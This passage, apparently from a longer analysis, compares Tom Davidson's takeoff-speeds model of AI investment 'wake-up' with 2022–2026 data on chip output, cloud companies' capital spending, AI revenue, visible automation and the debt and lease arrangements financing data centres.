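**(97% + 25% + 31%) ÷ 2.303 ≈ 0.66 orders of magnitude a year**

Effective compute then grows about 4.6-fold a year. Almost half of this growth comes from moving chips into the largest run, and the 25% for computation per dollar continues the old trend. At first, wake-up therefore works mainly by leading AI developers to buy more chips and concentrate them in the largest run.

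When the share of chips reaches its cap, the 97% falls to 22% and the sum drops to 0.34. Davidson rounds the later pace to 0.4, which is reasonable if chip research has begun to produce results by then. To reach 0.4, computation per dollar would have to grow at about 39%, which it does about four years after wake-up in the calculation above.

His toy calculation therefore has a fast phase that ends when no further concentration is possible, followed by a slower one that depends on factories and research. Faster concentration ends the first phase sooner but does not speed up the second.

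### More chips or dearer chips

Spending more on chips does not necessarily buy more of them. If buyers double their spending but manufacturers can increase output by only 20%, buyers get 20% more chips at an average price two-thirds higher.

Davidson leaves these price rises out. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending more on chips means buying more chips, and getting more computation per dollar means each chip can do more. He assumes that the newest chips cost about $10,000 each over the long run, so manufacturers improve them to sell more chips rather than to charge more. Likewise, if AI companies double salaries but keep the same staff, he counts no increase in research.

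His 22% is therefore a forecast of production, and nobody can test it from company budgets alone. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars. Some of the increase in spending pays for better chips, and some goes to the seller as profit. A 200% rise in spending could therefore buy far fewer than 200% more chips and still add a lot of computing power.

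Shipments of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, grew in both number and quality in the third quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to two million H100 equivalents, because a larger share were powerful models. The average TPU shipped therefore had about 20% more computing power. Davidson calls his own separation of more chips from better ones conceptually confused, partly because a new factory often provides both at once.

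Higher prices still have some effect on AI progress. An AI developer that outbids other buyers gets chips that would have gone to video games or ordinary cloud computing, so more of the world's computing power goes to AI even though the total stays the same. High prices also give manufacturers a reason to expand, and high salaries draw some people out of other well-paid work. Davidson accepts this, but thinks the effect becomes small once trained people run short.

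### What money can't buy quickly

How soon extra money becomes computing power depends on what it buys. A developer can rent existing chips at once if it outbids other customers. Getting new chips from an existing factory depends on how much spare capacity it has. Data centres that use a gigawatt of electricity take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and chip factories take two to five years. A laboratory that raises money for a new factory today might not train anything on that factory's chips until 2030.

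The factory is also only one stage of production. An AI processor needs stacks of very fast memory beside it, and a packaging plant has to join the two. The data centre then needs networking equipment, cooling and a connection to the electricity grid. If memory makers can supply only enough for one million processors, a second million can't be used. Extra spending speeds up production only when it increases the supply of the scarcest input, and another input may then become the scarcest.

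A Stanford course page illustrates this with chip production growing 45% a year, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%. It concludes that energy limits growth in usable computing power to 15% a year. That is much too low as a forecast, because data centres can take electricity from other users or generate their own, and newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. The order of the figures is more believable, since power stations and grid lines generally take longer to expand than chip output.

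The compute used to train AI models has grown much faster than the power required. According to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), training compute doubled every five months, while the power required doubled about every year. Compute therefore grew more than fivefold a year, with more efficient chips and longer runs making up the difference.

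Expanding AI computing also takes a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At the same ratios, doubling the world's 20 million H100 equivalents would take another 31 gigawatts and $1 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the electricity that AI already used in mid-2026 to the consumption of New York state. Better chips would reduce both figures, but the world would still have to add roughly as much supply as New York state uses, at sites where a grid company could deliver it.

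By 2026, customers wanted more computation than developers could supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reported that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged. These shortages fit Davidson's prediction that production, not willingness to pay, would limit computing power after wake-up.

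They also show a competition for chips that his spending loop leaves out. Paying customers bring in money for bigger training runs, but serving them takes chips the developer could have used for training. If new chips are slow to arrive, a popular product could temporarily leave less computation for the next model.

### How Davidson's rates compare with recent growth

Computing power has grown much faster than Davidson expected it to after wake-up. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a continuous rate of 92%. Davidson's rate was 47%, made up of 22% for the number of chips and 25% for their quality. Actual growth was even faster in 2023, at about sixfold. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

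The total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, even faster than new sales, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The surge of 2023 raised that average. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

Part of the difference from Davidson's forecast comes from performance per dollar, which has improved by 49% a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, or 40% as a continuous rate, compared with his initial 25%. It barely moved until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average over these few years may not last. Epoch AI bases the figure on what buyers spent, so it already includes Nvidia's large profits and the rise in prices.

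Subtracting the 40% from the 92% leaves about 52% annual growth in real spending on AI chips. That is more than double Davidson's 22%, but his figure covered all chips, and AI chips can grow faster for a while by replacing other kinds. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026) documents this shift at TSMC. If TSMC's revenue grew at 22% a year and its AI business at 52%, AI would account for all of its revenue in less than four years. After that, its AI chip production could grow no faster than the company as a whole. So the 22% is too low as a forecast of AI chip output in the mid-2020s, but it might still be about right for the growth that new factories can sustain.

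Davidson also underestimated how fast the largest training runs would grow. Their cost has been rising 3.5-fold a year and their computation fivefold, which are continuous rates of 125% and 161%. He expected 97% and 122% in the first years after wake-up. But the world's stock of AI computing power grew so fast that the largest run's share of it rose by only about 42% a year, much less than the 75% he assumed. Developers have relied more on new chips and less on concentrating existing ones than he assumed, which leaves more room for concentration later.

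Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in training compute, but runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth. At that pace, a four-month run becomes a twelve-month run in two and a half years. A developer whose run took much longer than that would finish it on old chips, with old algorithms, while competitors started new runs with better ones.

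For software, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. That is a continuous growth rate of 59% to 166% a year, and the low end is almost twice Davidson's 31%. If research on language models grew at 36% a year, as Besiroglu's count of authors suggests, the return to software research would be between 1.6 and 4.6. Davidson's 1.25 now looks too low for the systems that developers are building, though his discount for AGI could still be right, because researchers measure these gains on tasks that current models can already attempt.

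| Continuous yearly growth | Davidson, first years after wake-up | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of new AI chips | 47% | 92% |
| Computation per dollar | 25% | 40% |
| Real spending on AI chips | 22% (all chips) | about 52% |
| Share of world computing power in the largest run | 75% | about 42% |
| Cost of the largest run | 97% | 125% |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 31% | 59–166% |

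Recent growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency adds up to between 1.0 and 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.66 that Davidson expected just after wake-up. The later revision of his model has twelvefold yearly growth, which is near the bottom of that range. These figures don't test his forecast for chip research, because they measure results rather than research budgets. The argument for a research lag therefore still stands, and research money that arrived after 2022 probably contributed little to the recent gains in performance per dollar.

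### From effective compute to ability

The gain in useful ability from a given increase in effective compute can change. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. Training compute for the leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, without a change in trend, so the difference seems to come more from a new way of using compute than from a surge in training budgets.

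Extra spending can also make a model more capable after training, by paying for more computation each time someone uses it. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model produced 100 solutions to each maths problem and a checking step picked the best. The results improved as much as they would have with a model 30 times larger. A company that could not afford such a large model might therefore match the larger model's results on a few valuable problems, though it would pay extra for every answer. In Davidson's forecasting model, allowing this extra computation to substitute for a larger model shortens the time to AGI by about five years.

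Counting FLOP understates how much useful work this spending buys, because AI agents' speed on long tasks depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Davidson's three channels also leave out data and the simulated environments in which AI systems practise. A developer might have enough chips to train a system to run a small business but lack realistic examples of someone doing it over several months. It could pay experts to create the examples or build a simulation for the system to practise in. Davidson thinks the omission could mean takeoff is slower or faster than his model predicts, depending on how quickly developers can obtain the data. AI could improve faster than effective compute implies if money produces these materials quickly, but if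 each new kind of task needs years of careful collection, developers would have to wait for the data before they could use extra chips.

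## AI spending and visible automation from 2022 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $155 billion on long-lived assets in 2022 and about the same in 2023. By October 2026 they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year. Nearly all of this money goes into data centres and their equipment, although Amazon's total also includes warehouses and delivery trucks.

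### What the largest cloud companies spent

| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 29 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 155 | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |
| Growth on the previous year | | 0% | 62% | 66% | 73–78% |
| US GDP | 26,055 | 27,812 | 29,298 | 30,762 | about 32,600 |
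| Total as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.2–2.3% |

Most of these figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, in which the investor Charles Fitzgerald adds up figures from company accounts. He includes finance leases, under which a company receives servers and pays for them over their working life. The earlier figures for Microsoft and Meta are calculated from his growth rates, and most of the other 2022 figures come from Wachter and Wachter. The latest guidance comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)* (2026), except the 2026 figure, which assumes 6% growth in dollar terms.

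The companies' accounts match Fitzgerald's totals. Alphabet reported buying $32.3 billion of property and equipment in 2023, $52.5 billion in 2024 and $91.4 billion in 2025. Amazon reported $131.8 billion of cash purchases in 2025 and another $2.9 billion of finance leases, which add up to Fitzgerald's $134.7 billion. The GDP shares only give a sense of scale, because some of the money is spent abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of this spending is in the United States.

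Wachter and Wachter's slides, which also cover Oracle, show a similar rise, from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. Some of their statements don't match their table. They write under a chart that spending tripled by 2026, but their figures show it growing almost fivefold. They also write that spending in 2025 already exceeded the telecommunications peak of about 1.5% of GDP, but their table puts 2025 spending at 1.2%.

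That 1.2% is too low because the slides put Microsoft's 2025 spending at only $65 billion. This looks like its cash purchases for the financial year that ended in June, which would leave out six months of rapid growth and all the finance leases. With Microsoft at $118 billion, the five companies spent $434 billion, or 1.4% of GDP, and their forecast growth for 2026 falls from 98% to 74%. The slides also show US GDP growing only about 3% in dollar terms in 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth that quarter at 6.2%. These corrections have little effect on the slides' estimate that companies are investing as if AI equipment had become 2.7 times as productive. Microsoft's fuller figures raise spending before and after the start of the boom by similar proportions.

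Whether AI spending had passed the telecom boom by 2025 depends on how one measures that boom. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, puts the telecom peak at 1.2% of GDP in 2000, and by that measure AI spending had passed it. He cites a consensus forecast that data-centre spending will reach 3.1% of GDP in 2027. That is less than half the 6.6% that housing reached in 2005, but spending would be growing by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, compared with 0.5 for housing at its fastest and 0.15 for telecoms.

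### Rising forecasts and rising prices

TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, tracks the four companies in the table plus Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October 2026 estimate that the nine would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of 60%.

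A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) had implied growth of only about 24% for 2026. The firm raised its estimate to 61% in February, 79% in May, 98% in August and then 106%. Professional industry analysts had therefore badly underestimated these companies' spending only months in advance.

TrendForce also raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, because complete server systems cost more, shortages had raised component prices, and some suppliers wanted payment in advance to guarantee delivery. None of these gives a cloud company more computing power for its money, and advance payment only moves spending to an earlier year.

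Until late 2025, large data-centre operators' spending and the capacity they added grew at similar rates. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) found that their quarterly spending grew by almost 180% in three years, while the capacity they added each quarter grew by 170%. Memory then became scarce, and TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by about 270% in 2026 and that memory chips of all kinds would account for 47% of cloud companies' capital spending that year and 68% in 2027.

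Those shares imply that spending on everything except memory would fall in 2027. If a budget of 100 grows to 150 and memory's share rises from 47% to 68%, the remainder shrinks from 53 to 48. A fall is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that AI server shipments will grow by almost 36%, so the 68% may be too high. But memory makers are clearly receiving a large part of the extra money.

Memory makes up 47% of the $957 billion for 2026, or about $450 billion. If all of it had risen in price as much as server memory, the same chips would have cost about $122 billion at the old prices. By this rough calculation, the total would have been about $629 billion, only 35% more than in 2025. The companies' actual purchases probably grew more than that, since some kinds of memory rose less in price, although other components also became more expensive.

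The 106% may also be too high because TrendForce seems to have counted Microsoft's leases in 2026 but not in 2025. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) treated a $190 billion outlook for Microsoft as growth of about 130%, which implies that Microsoft spent about $83 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's figure is $118 billion, including $29 billion of finance leases. If TrendForce's October forecast also leaves out the 2025 leases, adding the $35 billion difference to 2025 lowers the growth for all nine companies to about 91%.

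### What people could see of automation

Revenue from AI products grew quickly from a very small base. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. BriefGlance's *AI Capex Surge Expected to Continue as Hyperscalers Spend $700B in 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, with $50 billion expected by the end of June 2026. These figures are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year.

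At the end of 2025 the two companies together were earning about $29 billion a year. That was 7% of what the four cloud companies spent that year, and about 1% of the $3 trillion that 6% of tasks would be worth. Other companies also earned money from AI, by renting out computers or improving their advertising, so $29 billion understates the industry's sales. Even so, sales in 2025 were far too low to suggest that AI was doing 6% of the world's cognitive work.

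AI's performance on paid work then improved very fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, which real clients paid for, at least as well as a professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

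Each project combines many tasks, so these scores are not shares of tasks in Davidson's sense. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks and fails if any one goes wrong. An agent that succeeds at each task 69% of the time, independently, will finish about 2.5% of projects. If it improves to 91.5%, it will finish 41%. So an agent might have been able to do a good deal of paid work in 2025 and still have finished hardly any projects. But freelance projects are easier to hand over than most office work, because they come with a written brief and need little knowledge of the client's business.

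Programming changed most visibly. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). Its engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though they increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. The volume of code is a poor measure of its value, and writing code is a small part of the economy. If programmers earn 2% of the world's wages and spend half their time writing code, an AI that does all the writing covers 1% of tasks.

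Changes in employment were harder to find. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that the number of call-centre workers worldwide had fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests that AI contributed, but it is small for an occupation so exposed to chatbots.

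The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the money buys imports. Including the stock-market boom, he put the gain at about 0.6%. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Davidson's reasoning implies that output would be about 6% higher if organisations were already using AI for 6% of cognitive work. Actual use was therefore probably well below 6% in late 2026, regardless of how much AI could do.

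### ChatGPT and the change of trend

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts the four companies' capital spending about a decade ago at $31 billion, which implies growth of roughly 25% to 30% a year up to 2022. According to Epoch AI, spending by the four and Oracle grew by 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. Expressed as a continuous rate, growth rose from about 25% to 54% a year. The trend did not change as much after any later event.

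The 72% figure slightly overstates the boom because Epoch AI starts measuring after a weak period. Based on full-year totals, the four companies' spending grew by 39% a year from 2022 to 2025, which is still faster than before.

The companies responded at different times. Microsoft, already a partner of OpenAI, raised its spending by 45% in 2023. Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut theirs that year, and Google took more than a year to speed up even though ChatGPT had set off a "Code Red" there. Some of this delay came from the time construction takes rather than from doubt. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), much of any year's spending follows from decisions made years earlier. Budgets for 2023 mostly reflected what executives believed before ChatGPT.

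Automation can't have been the main cause of the rise in spending, since AI was bringing in very little revenue and Davidson thought it could do less than 1% of tasks. ChatGPT was an impressive demonstration that millions of people could try, and it also threatened Google's search business. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CIO Dive that spending and capacity had ballooned since "AI fever took hold".

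### The spending plans of 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, which R&D World lists as a plan to spend $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. The large cloud companies soon published their own plans. According to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* (2025), Amazon budgeted $105 billion for the year, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta $65 billion. Their combined plans implied growth of about 40%, but their actual spending grew by about 70%.

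Despite the dramatic announcements, spending growth across the four companies rose only slightly, from 62% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. The plans look like a continuation of the boom that began in 2023. Amazon's executives attributed their plans to demand for AI services and dismissed the worry that cheaper models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would reduce spending. Demand was real, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, increased its capital spending by 81% in 2025 while its sales grew by 20%, because it was building for customers it expected to have later.

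Microsoft briefly pulled back in late 2024, when it slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors to expect slower growth in spending. It reversed that forecast a quarter later. Fitzgerald does not know why Microsoft pulled back, though it was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time. Davidson's model does not include this kind of hesitation after investors have woken up.

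### Coding agents and the upward revisions of 2026

The best evidence of a response to actual automation is the spread of coding agents, AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Code that write, run and correct programs with little human help. Customers spent heavily on them, and if the June forecast was right, Anthropic's revenue rose more than fivefold in six months.

The cloud companies had planned a large increase in spending before most of that revenue arrived. In January 2026, their guidance was for at least $640 billion, 54% more than they had spent in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) shows this guidance rising by another 14% by July. Demand for AI agents probably accounts for part of the later rise, but so do higher prices, since TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's outlook to more expensive components.

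Even after these revisions, spending in 2026 was close to the trend that began in 2023. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* calculated that the trend would take Oracle and the four larger companies to $770 billion in 2026. The four companies' October guidance, plus Wachter and Wachter's forecast for Oracle, comes to about $795 billion. Coding agents may have prevented a slowdown that analysts had expected, but they did not produce a visible second acceleration.

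They did change what AI companies seemed to be worth. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. A gain like that can persuade other investors that they are missing an opportunity. But it reflects Anthropic's expected earnings as well as its current ones.

### The share sell-off of February 2026

In February 2026 investors began to sell shares in companies whose work AI might take over. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that software companies' shares fell a third from a recent peak. On 23 February IBM's shares fell 13%. The S&P 500 index of large American companies was still almost exactly where it had ended 2025, so investors were changing their minds about which companies would do well rather than about the market as a whole.

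One cause was a post by Citrini Research, which presented it as a scenario, not a forecast. In it, companies start laying off staff in early 2026 because AI has made their jobs unnecessary. Profits and share prices rise, and companies spend the profits on more computing power for AI. Output grows quickly, but the gains go to the owners of that computing power while white-collar workers move to worse-paid jobs. Citrini called the resulting output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. The scenario includes Davidson's full spending loop, in which profits from automation pay for more AI.

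The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, links the sell-off partly to investors' worries about progress in existing tools such as Claude Code. They feared that AI would work too well, whereas most earlier warnings had been about a bubble.

The center asked finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom over the next five years would substantially reduce the value of companies with many white-collar staff. With responses weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed. The economist Anil Kashyap objected that the scenario has large organisations responding far faster than is plausible. His objection also applies to wake-up, because revenue from automation will arrive slowly if large employers adapt slowly.

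The sell-off does not seem to have changed AI spending. On 6 February, before IBM's shares fell, Axios put the four companies' plans for 2026 at about $650 billion. Two days after the shares fell, TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) projected that spending by eight companies would grow by 61%, the same rate as in 2025. Companies raised their spending guidance in April, but TrendForce attributes the increases to demand for AI.

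Many investors nonetheless started to treat the automation of office work as something that could affect share prices within a few years. They responded by selling shares in the companies likely to be hurt by it. Selling a software company's shares doesn't in itself fund data centres, and it may leave that company with less money to spend on AI.

### How the boom compares with Davidson's forecast

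TrendForce's 106% is a continuous growth rate of 72%, more than three times the 22% that Davidson assumed for spending on chips after wake-up. But his figure counts chips and companies report dollars, so the gap narrows as the measure gets closer to his:

| Growth in 2026 | Yearly | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Nine companies' capital spending (TrendForce) | 106% | 72% |
| The same, with Microsoft's leases in both years | about 91% | 65% |
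| Four largest US companies' capital spending | about 75% | 56% |
| Nine companies' spending, with memory at old prices | about 35% | 30% |
| AI servers shipped (TrendForce) | 32% | 28% |
| Davidson's assumption for chips after wake-up | 25% | 22% |

The number of AI servers was growing only a little faster than Davidson expected chip production to grow. Newer servers contain more and better chips, so computing power grew much faster than the number of servers. Even so, the comparison supports his view that factory capacity would limit growth once buyers had plenty of money.

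His assumption that everyone wakes up at the same time fits less well. Microsoft's spending accelerated in 2023, and Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's in 2024. The Chinese companies are later still, and TrendForce describes them as entering a new investment cycle, with spending by the largest four up by more than 80% in 2026. Companies seem to be waking up in groups, because they have either different thresholds or different access to chips.

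### Whether AI had reached 6% of tasks

Spending took off in mid-2023, so the question for the model is whether AI could readily automate 6% of tasks by then. Nobody measured this. But Davidson's central curve puts the requirement at about 10^30.7 FLOP of effective compute with 2020 algorithms, and it is possible to estimate how close the largest training runs had come. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and for Grok 4 in 2025 it is 5 × 10^26. If algorithms improved at a continuous rate of 59% to 166% a year after 2020, the totals are:

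| | FLOP in the largest run | Gain from better algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 6- to 145-fold | 10^26.1 to 10^27.5 |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 19- to 4,000-fold | 10^28.0 to 10^30.3 |
| 2026, if the largest run grew fivefold | 2.5 × 10^27 | 34- to 21,000-fold | 10^28.9 to 10^31.7 |

By this measure, AI was at least a thousandfold short of the threshold when spending took off, and might have crossed it in 2026. The ranges are very wide because estimates of algorithmic progress differ. Davidson himself thinks the easier tasks are more spread out, which lowers the requirement to about 10^29.4, but the 2023 systems were still almost a hundredfold short of that.

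AI may have crossed the threshold early, and the curve may be wrong. Davidson's cruder calculation puts the minimum for 6% of tasks at only about 10^27 FLOP, which GPT-4 may have exceeded. His own estimate of less than 1% relied on revenue, which can lag behind ability. If so, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could already have taken over trillions of dollars' worth of routine writing, translation and customer service, and executives were the first to notice.

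This reading fits poorly with Davidson's one-year condition. If AI could readily automate 6% of tasks in early 2023, any organisation that made it a priority could have automated them by early 2024. Thousands of companies did, so some of them should have been doing noticeably more with the same staff by 2024, but three years later Furman still found little sign of this in the productivity figures. The systems that brought in large revenues in 2026 were also far more capable than GPT-4, which suggests that customers had been waiting for better AI, not only for their own organisations to adapt.

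The other reading is that investors acted before the threshold was reached. In 2024 the four cloud companies spent $251 billion, while OpenAI finished the year with annualised revenue of $6 billion. By September 2026 Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The people making these decisions expected demand, though some may have been equally worried about falling behind their rivals.

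This explanation fits the timing better, but the executives' foresight was limited. If they had known in 2022 what they would want by 2026, they would have ordered memory, power equipment and buildings much sooner, when these were cheaper. In 2025 they spent more than they had planned, and in 2026 they raised their plans again. They seem to have looked a year or two ahead and extended their plans each time AI improved. They had more foresight than the investors in Davidson's model have before wake-up, but far less than the planner in GATE.

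Davidson's proposed trigger fits the evidence better than his 6% threshold. He thought an impressive demonstration was the most likely trigger, and ChatGPT was one. If ChatGPT prompted technology companies to invest more when AI could do about 1% of tasks, then 6% was too high a threshold for them. A model with a 6% threshold would have projected investment at its old pace through 2023 and 2024, and probably through 2025.

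Visible automation improved enormously between October 2025 and November 2026, but spending growth stayed close to its trend. Growth is forecast to slow in 2027, to 60% according to TrendForce, or to about 37% if the four US companies spend the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely. A later threshold might still matter for people who had not yet been convinced.

These forecasts do not rule out a second wake-up, because when buyers want more than factories can make, prices will rise first and deliveries later, as new factories open. Memory prices soared in 2026, and Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Some of the new demand may therefore have raised prices and lengthened waiting lists. TrendForce expects factories starting up in the second half of 2027 to help raise that year's supply of memory for servers and AI chips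 by 27%.

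## What could slow or reverse the rise in spending

The companies building the most AI data centres now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX at more than $1.3 trillion in 2027. The agency expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

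Free operating cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. It can turn negative within two years even at a healthy company. If a company generates $100 billion in the first year and has capital expenditure of $70 billion, and those amounts grow by 20% and 60% a year respectively, it has $30 billion left over in the first year and $8 billion in the second, and is $35 billion short in the third.

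In its models, the agency generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and capital expenditure will grow more slowly in 2028, so the recovery in cash flow depends partly on a slowdown in spending. The agency has already revised its view of the boom. Earlier in 2026, according to Fi-Desk's *Ratings & Analysis*, it expected the five largest cloud companies to spend $1 trillion in 2029 and their cash flow to start recovering in 2027 or 2028.

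### How the companies pay

The Dallas Fed cites estimates of $500 billion to $600 billion of investment since 2023. Cloud companies seem to have funded a significant part of this early boom from retained earnings.

By the third quarter of 2026, those earnings no longer covered the companies' spending. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports from company filings that Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion that quarter, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet was $9.1 billion short and Oracle $5.4 billion. In eight days from late October, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet borrowed $50 billion and €15 billion.

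The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined this borrowing in its November 2026 report on financial stability. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of borrowing by American nonfinancial companies with good credit ratings in 2026, up from below 6% in 2023.

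Companies also rent data centres that others have borrowed to build. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a note from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, describes a common arrangement. Investors set up a separate company, which borrows privately to build the data centre. A large technology company takes a minority stake, commits to a long lease or to buying the computing power, and may add guarantees.

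The guarantees matter because the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. American data-centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but AI equipment typically has a useful life of only four to six, so tenants want shorter leases that they can renew (Fortune, 2026). To reassure the landlord, the tenant often guarantees part of the property's value. If it guarantees that a $10 billion data centre will be worth $6 billion when it leaves, and the building then fetches only $4 billion, the tenant owes $2 billion. American accounting rules let the tenant leave the renewal period out of its lease liabilities unless renewal is "reasonably certain".

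The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion in leases that seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, had signed but that had not yet begun. It counted another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a buyer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. The seven companies' ordinary debt was about $800 billion.

Most of the $3 trillion is the companies' own leases and orders, and about 4% is guarantees for other companies, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which rebuilt the figure from the companies' filings. The total, which is easy to misread as hidden debt, is also a maximum. Nvidia's largest guarantee, for up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, pays out only if a tenant becomes insolvent or leaves certain missed payments unresolved, and it declines over 20 years. The orders and leases are still obligations,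 though, and will keep some spending going after executives have changed their minds, as instalments on shares did for the railways of the 1840s.

Suppliers also help finance AI spending. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes chipmakers that hold shares in smaller AI companies and guarantee the resale value of chips those companies use as collateral for loans. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a customer and the customer spends it on chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $1 billion before anyone has paid for an AI product. If demand from paying customers then disappoints, the chipmaker loses both future sales and the value of its stake.

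### What would make lenders stop

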